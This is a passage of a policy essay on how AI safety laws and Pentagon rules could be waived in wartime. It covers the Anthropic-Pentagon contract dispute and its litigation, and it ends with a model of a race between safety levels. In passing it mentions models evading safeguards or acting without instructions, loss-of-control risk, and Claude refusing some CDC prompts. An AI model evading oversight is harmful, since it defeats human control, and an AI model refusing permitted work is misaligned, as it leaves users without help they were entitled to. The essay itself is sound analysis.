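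The AI laws in California and New York have no equivalent of Article 46. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and protects whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Developers must publish a safety framework, as well as a report before they release a new model. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* lists the report's contents, which include the model's intended uses, its restrictions and a summary of the risk assessment. Large developers must also send the state's emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law.

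New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

The governors of California and New York have general emergency powers that they could use to suspend these laws. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor suspend a regulatory statute if strict compliance would hinder the response to an emergency. A "state of war emergency" begins automatically when an enemy attacks the United States, or when the federal government warns that an attack is probable or imminent. New York's governor can suspend statutes for up to 30 days at a time during a declared disaster, though it is unclear whether a distant war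 would count as one. In either state, the governor would have to explain how publishing a safety report hindered the emergency response.

Even without the governor's help, a developer could publish very little during a war and still comply with SB 53. The law lets companies redact their published documents to protect national security, as long as they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

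The Pentagon's best-known AI rule, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive binds the department but not its suppliers. Much of what the armed forces do with frontier models also falls outside it, because a language model that only summarizes intelligence reports, for example, is not a weapon.

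Some autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials on top of the normal one. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three officials must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need". Almost any promising weapon would meet that condition in a great-power war. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole.

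Even in peacetime, it is unclear how much the review restrains anyone. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The outlet noted that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for those that did. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a provision requiring the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reason and expected duration. The notice could include a classified annex and would not stop a waiver, but it would let lawmakers know that the review had been waived.

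The Barrier Removal Board, part of the January 2026 AI strategy, might also be able to waive Directive 3000.09, because the directive is not a statute. The directive reserves waivers for the deputy secretary, and a department lawyer could argue that this specific rule prevails over the board's general power. But the under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board and leads its monthly meetings on removing obstacles, also sits on the senior review before development.

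Hegseth's strategy also requires the department to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. This preserves safeguards in one respect, because a public model has presumably been tested by its developer. But it leaves the Pentagon little time to run its own tests, and a wartime secretary could ask for models before their release. The strategy also sets a 180-day deadline for the "any lawful use" contract term, which is at the center of the dispute with Anthropic.

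China's counterpart to these powers resembles the American Defense Production Act more than a waiver. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, the standing committee of the national legislature decides on mobilization. If the country faces a direct threat, the government and the Central Military Commission can act immediately while reporting to the committee. They can requisition property and equipment from companies and individuals, with compensation, and impose special controls on industries such as telecommunications and information networks.

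China's mobilization law also makes most adults liable for defense service, which includes supporting military operations. Chinese officials would therefore have a stronger legal basis for keeping a laboratory's engineers at work than an American president has under the Defense Production Act. The law does not address AI safety, but a company subject to these powers would have little chance of withholding a model the military wanted.

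### The June 2026 directives

In June 2026 President Trump signed two directives that seemed to move in the other direction. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the first, an executive order of 2 June, as part of a turn away from the administration's earlier hands-off policy. The order has the National Security Agency decide which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then submit those models for government review before release, which gives them time to fix any flaws. Klare attributes the change partly to rogue behavior by advanced models and partly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was very good at finding security holes in software.

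The review is voluntary, so a developer could skip it without a waiver. It also takes place before public release, and giving a new model only to the armed forces would not be a public release. Such a transfer is the most likely way for an unfinished model to enter a war.

The second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on 5 June and applies to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It orders them to adopt AI faster but also requires rigorous testing and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Officials were supposed to submit standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks by early October.

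The memorandum also says that no company may be able to disable, degrade or materially change a model that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Commanders have reason to want this rule, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a system during a battle. But a developer sometimes discovers a dangerous flaw only after delivery. It could warn the government but would need permission to withdraw or repair the model. That decision would rest with the government, which would have the strongest reasons to keep the model running and might understand it less well than the developer does.

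Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, as far as the law permits. Agency heads may set up waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. These waivers could help a developer keep its usage restrictions, because an agency can keep using a supplier it needs despite a disagreement over terms. The January memorandum sets no such time limit or reporting duty for the Barrier Removal Board.

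Observers disagree about whether the memorandum tightened the rules. Klare emphasizes its testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses it of offering only lip service to civil liberties in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum revoked some restrictions from the Biden administration. These readings are compatible because the memorandum calls for more assurance that AI will work as the military intends but also removes some limits on what the military may use it for.

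Presidential limits on AI give little protection because a later president can cancel them. In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, with a companion framework that prohibited certain uses, including removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's and its associated guidance without a great-power war or a vote in Congress. A future president could cancel the 2026 testing requirements as easily. Outsiders could not sue to keep them, because Trump's memorandum states that it creates no enforceable rights, and part of the policy is in a classified annex.

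It also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a modest revision of how the directive defines levels of autonomy. These definitions determine which weapons need senior review, so a secretary could exempt a whole class of weapons by redefining it, without signing a waiver.

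### Rules that take a vote

The European Union recently showed how quickly a legislature can postpone AI rules. The AI Act's requirements for many high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Parliament and the member states agreed, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The main dates are now as follows.

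| Applies from | Part of the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first banned practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems for making sexual images of people without consent or of children |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring |
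| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

Passing the regulation took about eight months in peacetime, for an uncontroversial reason, and a war would presumably speed up the process. The regulation delayed some rules, but it also added bans and gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers to inspect and fine some companies, which shows that lawmakers who reopen a statute can also tighten it. The postponement also means that Article 46 will have little effect until December 2027, since few of the requirements it relaxes apply yet.

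The US Congress could pass a law that overrides state AI laws. Republican leaders tried to attach such a measure to the annual defense bill in late 2025 but gave up after opposition from both parties. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order could not repeal those laws, because a president cannot override a valid state statute without authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

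In wartime the federal government might get much the same result for its own suppliers without a new law. If it issued an order under the Defense Production Act, section 707 could shield a developer from state penalties. Courts have also displaced state law to protect military contractors. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met:

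1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A developer might use this defense if a model built for the Pentagon injured someone. The specifications could be too imprecise, since nobody can describe a frontier model's behavior as precisely as a helicopter's escape hatch, the part at issue in *Boyle*. The duty to warn is more useful for safety, because it would give a company that hoped to rely on the defense a good reason to tell the government what its tests had found and which tests it had not finished.

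Congress had not passed industry-wide rules for frontier AI by June 2026. That month, the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for the military's use of AI into its draft of the 2027 defense policy bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would write the review process in the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 into law and spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The department would also have to collect data on failures and near misses.

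The draft prohibits the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This would restore by statute roughly what Trump's memorandum had removed five days before the committee finished its work. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also ban AI from nuclear targeting. Most of the committee text came from two senior Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI.

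Even if Congress adopted the review process along with its waiver, the deputy secretary could still lift the review for urgent military need. The draft also gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds. A budget cut can leave a testing rule in force without the staff to apply it, and it attracts less attention than a repeal.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill from Gillibrand and the Republican senator Jim Banks that would require reports from AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more. The companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights and any past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without instructions. They would have to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and dangerous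 flaws or worrying behavior within seven days of judging them material. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

These deadlines are shorter than California's, and the information would go to the people deciding whether to use the model in a war. The bill covers loss of control as well as espionage, which is unusual for a defense measure. It would require companies to report a model's dangerous behavior, but its guidance is voluntary, so they would not necessarily have to fix that behavior. The Pentagon could still deploy the model after reading the report.

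### Ranking the rules by how easily they give way

| What it takes | Rule | Who decides, and within what limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | AI Act, for exclusively military systems | No decision needed |
| Nothing | SB 53's risk assessments, for lawful federal activity | No decision needed |
| Nothing | China's 2023 rules, for services not offered to the public | No decision needed |
| Nothing | US review of frontier models before public release | The developer may decline |
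| A signature | Pentagon requirements not set by Congress | Barrier Removal Board, with no stated end date |
| A signature | Senior review of autonomous weapons | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need |
| A signature | Testing duties in the June 2026 memorandum | The president, at any time |
| A signature | State AI laws, during an emergency | The governor, if compliance hinders the response |
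| A signature | EU assessment of high-risk systems before use | National regulator, temporarily and subject to objections |
| A vote | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The state legislature, or Congress by overriding them |
| A vote | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | European Parliament and member states, apart from wartime measures under Article 347 |
| A vote | Ban on AI nuclear launch decisions, if enacted | Congress |

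A European regulator granting an exception under Article 46 has to give an exceptional reason, find that the system still meets the standard, and allow for objections from other governments. The Barrier Removal Board faces none of these conditions. The European procedure resembles the emergency authorizations Congress created for medicines in 2004. The board is more like something an agency might improvise under pressure, although the Pentagon set it up before any great-power war.

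The rules that are hardest to remove mostly protect civilians from commercial products. Military use is either not covered by rules or covered by rules that an official can lift. The statutes therefore offer the least protection in military use, where wartime pressure would be greatest. There are good reasons for some of this, since a legislature cannot vote on every weapon and an army may need to act within hours.

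In the earlier example, the armed forces want a wartime developer's AI-research model before testers can show that it is safe. The AI Act does not apply to a delivery for purely military use in the United States. Directive 3000.09 applies only if the model becomes part of a weapon. California's law would let the developer amend its framework and redact much of its explanation for the change. The June memorandum would be the most direct obstacle, because it requires the military's AI to be controllable and calls for testing to check that it is, but the president who signed it would also be the commander in chief asking for the model.

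## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers, refused the "any lawful use" contract term within weeks of the January 2026 strategy, and the government barred the company from defense work. Anthropic sued in two courts and has so far won one case and lost the other. The United States went to war with Iran the day after President Trump and Secretary Hegseth announced the ban, so judges had to decide how far to defer to the Pentagon while American forces were fighting.

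### Two restrictions in a military contract

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on uncontested evidence. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov. Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

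Anthropic protects its commercial models by training them to follow human values and intentions, running software that detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and making customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov had lighter safeguards. Its monitoring software could not block anything, and it recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see. Its usage policy was also looser, and by January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model could pick a target and launch a strike. Both prohibitions relied on the written policy alone, because Anthropic could not see what soldiers asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping them.

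In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December until early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, traded emails and draft contract language. Lin described the private negotiations as consistently respectful.

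### From the ultimatum to the ban

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them, and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The law is unsettled on whether the government can demand this.

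The threats were inconsistent, since a government compels the supply of products it can't do without and excludes products it considers too dangerous to keep. Lin later treated the inconsistency as evidence that officials never believed Anthropic was dangerous. The threats make more sense as bargaining, since either one gave Anthropic more reason to agree.

In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei refused to give the Pentagon the kind of access it wanted, saying he could not do so "in good conscience". He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

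Trump responded on social media at 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with Anthropic, even if it was unrelated to defense. Agencies not involved in the dispute, including the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission, removed Claude within days.

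The paperwork came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael also sent Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from all their systems. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) says it did not see the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

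Hegseth's post went well beyond the designation, which excluded Anthropic only from procurements involving national security systems. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about how the measures would affect them.

### Anthropic's reasons

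On autonomous weapons, Anthropic mostly argued that Claude wasn't good enough. Amodei told Michael that it could not yet do the job reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the military ran operations. A developer does have some advantage in judging reliability, because it has seen its model fail in far more settings than any one customer has. The argument is narrower than a moral objection to autonomous weapons, because it would no longer apply once models became reliable enough.

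This makes the weapons restriction an unusual usage restriction, because it rested on a judgment about whether the model was fit for the task.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance because it believed existing statutes were never written to address the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, so a promise to stay within the law would permit too much. It also thought the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

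Anthropic also said that giving up these limits would erode the purpose its founders created it to serve. But it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Those offers are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's charge that it wanted to "seize veto power" over military operations, because a company seeking a veto would be unlikely to offer to leave.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The government's case is strongest on what happens during an operation. Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone, and a commander can't plan properly around a term such as "autonomous" if the company that wrote it may interpret it differently during the operation. Lin found no evidence that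 Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself, but having to call the company for exceptions is already a considerable constraint on a commander.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute says that a vendor able to withhold, alter or condition access to critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer, 2026) adds the democratic argument that the federal government, including Congress, should set the terms of war, rather than a rich company with its own agenda.

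Pentagon officials also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, the restrictions would have made little difference to either side unless the Pentagon's plans or the law changed later, and either could change in a long war.

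Michael's memo also warned that AI models are opaque and that a hostile supplier might disable one during a battle or build hidden biases into it. Anthropic answered with detailed evidence that a deployed model does not change on its own and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. The department and its cloud providers also test each new version before anyone uses it. Government lawyers then dropped the claim about interference during a battle and argued instead that Anthropic could tamper with the next version before delivering it.

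That argument has some merit, because testers can miss a well-hidden flaw. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining objection was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic. It's not obvious that they should have trusted a quieter company more, since a supplier that declares its limits in a contract is easier to plan around than one that keeps the same doubts to itself.

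### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Much of the lost trust stemmed from one conversation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. It cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defense software company, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture.

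Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that the company did not object to this use of Claude, and Lin noted that Michael had identified no attempt to stop it. The government's evidence did not show whether the executive was worried about the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the work.

The war with Iran is presumably the "active military conflict" that the D.C. Circuit cited in April. Anthropic said in its lawsuit that the Pentagon used its tools in the opening attack. If so, American forces used Claude the day after the president told agencies to stop using it, as the phase-out period allowed. The military has confirmed, according to Fox News, that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and that humans made the final decisions. Neither statement establishes which tasks Claude performed. If soldiers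 had broken one of the two restrictions, Anthropic probably would not have known, because it can't see their prompts.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws with similar wording, and each sent Anthropic to a different court.

| | Law of 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
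| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a technology product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result by November 2026 | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, rehearing requested |

Lin ruled first, temporarily blocking Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that nobody had ever applied this designation to an American company, and that Trump's order would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026)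 quotes Lin as finding no support in the statute for the "Orwellian notion" behind the designation. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier, provided it did so lawfully. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay.

In her final ruling, on 27 August, she went further and held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael's memo helped Anthropic because it listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. The government replied that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after newspapers had reported the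 dispute.

She also ruled that the government should have heard Anthropic before punishing it, that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by defense contractors, and that the company did not fit the 2010 law's definition of a risk. Officials had kept treating Anthropic as a partner. In April the company briefed several agencies on its new model, Mythos. According to press reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk, began using the model.

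Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but she objected that officials had cited national security without giving reasons she could examine. She wrote that its "empty invocation" is "not a blank check". At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, report that the final judgment vacated the designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal.

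Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. This claim was the closest to the argument that steel companies used to regain their mills in 1952. Anthropic won on free speech, fair procedure and the wording of a statute. Of these three grounds, a wartime Congress could change only the statute.

### How the D.C. Circuit weighed the war

The D.C. Circuit had meanwhile refused, on 8 April, to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. A court deciding whether to grant a stay must weigh the harm to each side while the case continues. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the judges thought Anthropic risked only a "relatively contained" financial loss, whereas a stay would have courts managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict." NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to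 Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges called the legal questions novel and difficult and put the case on a fast schedule.

This passage shows the war's influence more plainly than any other in the litigation. The judges treated Anthropic's loss as financial, whereas Lin had also considered the effect on public debate if companies became afraid to criticize the government. But Lin had blocked the parallel designation thirteen days earlier, during the same war. The war gave the Pentagon a strong argument but didn't settle the outcome, which depended largely on which judges heard that argument.

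Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation. Judge Karen Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision. The panel split the same way on 25 September.

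Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, and the majority held that such manipulation requires no bad motive. Anthropic openly trains restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from doing what they wanted. In one documented case, the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

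The majority did not dispute that Anthropic lacks a remote off switch. It reasoned that each new version of Claude brings new training, and that the department could not be expected to use systems "trapped in amber". It also reasoned that Hegseth did not have to take less drastic measures, because he could prefer a clean break to examining how every contractor used Claude. Lin had found no urgency, but the majority concluded that the need to move quickly excused Hegseth from hearing Anthropic beforehand. The department heard the company's objections later and rejected them on 3 June.

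Henderson replied in her dissent that the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", show that Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind. In her view the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and becoming an official security threat. (The Clearinghouse summary has her arguing that Anthropic *did* meet the definition of a risk, which reverses her position.)

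The 2010 law requires an adversary and the 2018 law doesn't, so the two courts' rulings conflict less than they appear to. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law. On free speech, though, the courts disagreed about the same events. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public, while the majority concluded that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

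On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where nothing suggests hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

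If the September ruling stands, it will matter more than the April order, which balanced harms during one particular war. The ruling interprets a definition that doesn't mention war, so a secretary could use it in peacetime, including after the fighting stops.

### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). An encyclopedia article, *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*, describes the deal as rushed and as lacking the constraints Anthropic had sought. OpenAI says its terms reflect similar concerns. Amodei disagreed in a leaked internal memo, calling the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". His opinion deserves somewhat less weight because he had just lost the customer to a competitor.

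These accounts may be compatible. A company can accept "all lawful uses" and still add technical checks, or write into the contract that the Pentagon will obey surveillance law and its own directive on autonomous weapons. But a limit tied to an existing rule lasts only as long as that rule. Congress could loosen surveillance law in a war, and the Pentagon can rewrite its weapons directive or waive the senior review the directive requires. The same contract would then permit more than it did when the company signed it, whereas Anthropic's two restrictions would have continued to apply.

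Google and xAI would have faced the same demand, because the January strategy applies to any contract the department signs to buy AI services. Under a pure "any lawful use" term, neither company could forbid a lawful military use on its own. Google had dropped its public pledge against weapons work a year earlier. When Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, he was bargaining and may have exaggerated, but OpenAI's deal three days later suggests that he did have another supplier available.

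Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed one, which shows that not everyone who has run military operations saw Anthropic's restrictions as a threat to such operations.

### Exclusion instead of compulsion

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Ordering Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions would have led to a court fight he might have lost, while the designation needed little more than his signature. The Pentagon could also do without Claude, because it could buy a comparable model from OpenAI. Excluding Anthropic also made an example of the company, which Lin thought was the main purpose.

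But banning a supplier doesn't give the government the supplier's model. If one American developer were far ahead of the others during a war with China, a ban would hurt the armed forces more than the company, and officials would have a much stronger reason to try compulsion. There was a hint of compulsion even in February. Trump and Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months after they banned it, and Trump threatened prosecution if it didn't help. Anthropic had already offered to assist with the handover, so his power to compel it wasn't tested.

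Anthropic could also afford to refuse. Most of the revenue losses it faced would have come from Hegseth's boycott and the government-wide ban, and Lin blocked both within a month. The government's lawyers later cited the company's growth in the spring as proof that it had suffered no real harm, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after her injunction. A developer that earned most of its income from the Pentagon, or whose judge was slower or more deferential, would have found it much harder to keep refusing.

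The dispute did not test safeguards against loss of control, because the Pentagon wanted a model that Anthropic had already tested and released. Claude Gov may be a better guide to how safeguards would fare. Before the dispute, Anthropic supplied the military with a version whose monitoring couldn't intervene. That was a reasonable choice for vetted users with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects, but it shows that a developer may adjust its safeguards for a military customer through ordinary negotiation, without a war or a government order.

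The September ruling could also apply to safeguards. The majority counted it against Anthropic that the company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and its example of that training was the refusal to help make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Every major developer trains its models to refuse such requests. On the majority's reading, a secretary who found one of those refusals inconvenient could treat it as a supply-chain risk, even if the developer had good reasons for it. The department would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The court accepted both findings in this case.

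## Whether a country at war would accept more risk from AI

Because the Pentagon wanted a model that Anthropic had already tested, their dispute leaves open whether a government at war would want one before its developer had finished testing it. The argument that it would has four steps:

1. Losing a great-power war would be extremely costly.
2. A more capable AI model would make defeat less likely.
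3. Safeguards delay the model.
4. Leaders will therefore give up some safety to get the model sooner.

Any of the first three could be false in a particular war. Even if all three are true, the fourth depends on how much danger the leaders think they are adding.

### How much risk a leader might accept

Suppose that skipping a safeguard adds r to the probability of an AI catastrophe, which would cost C, and takes d off the probability of defeat, which would cost D. A leader who simply compared expected costs would skip the safeguard when

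r × C < d × D

or, equivalently, when r is less than d × (D/C).

Suppose, for illustration, that getting the model early cut the chance of defeat from 40 to 30 percent. A leader who thought defeat a tenth as bad as the catastrophe would accept at most 1 percent added risk of catastrophe. If the leader thought the two equally bad, the limit would be 10 percent. Compton's reported limit of three in a million is far stricter. With the same ten-point gain, a leader would set the limit that low only if they thought catastrophe about 33,000 times as bad as defeat.

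Some writers fear that officials would accept the higher figures. In a 2025 strategy paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Anyone who took the slogan literally would put D above C.

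The limit also depends on whose losses the leader counts. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so a president who considered only American lives would count about a twenty-fifth of the deaths in a worldwide catastrophe, and would accept about 25 times as much risk of one as a president who counted everyone's.

The enemy can also drop its safeguards in response. Neither side would then gain on the other, so d would be close to zero, but both would still run the extra risk.

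### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of response as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

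Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the same quantity as D/C in the threshold above.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds danger. The gain and the loss balance at

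s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1.

If every team's capability is public, the leading team can take precautions in proportion to its lead, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team would have to cut its own to s − Δ to catch up, and its expected payoff would then be s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The leader can therefore stay in front with any safety level up to Δ/e, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

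For two teams, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

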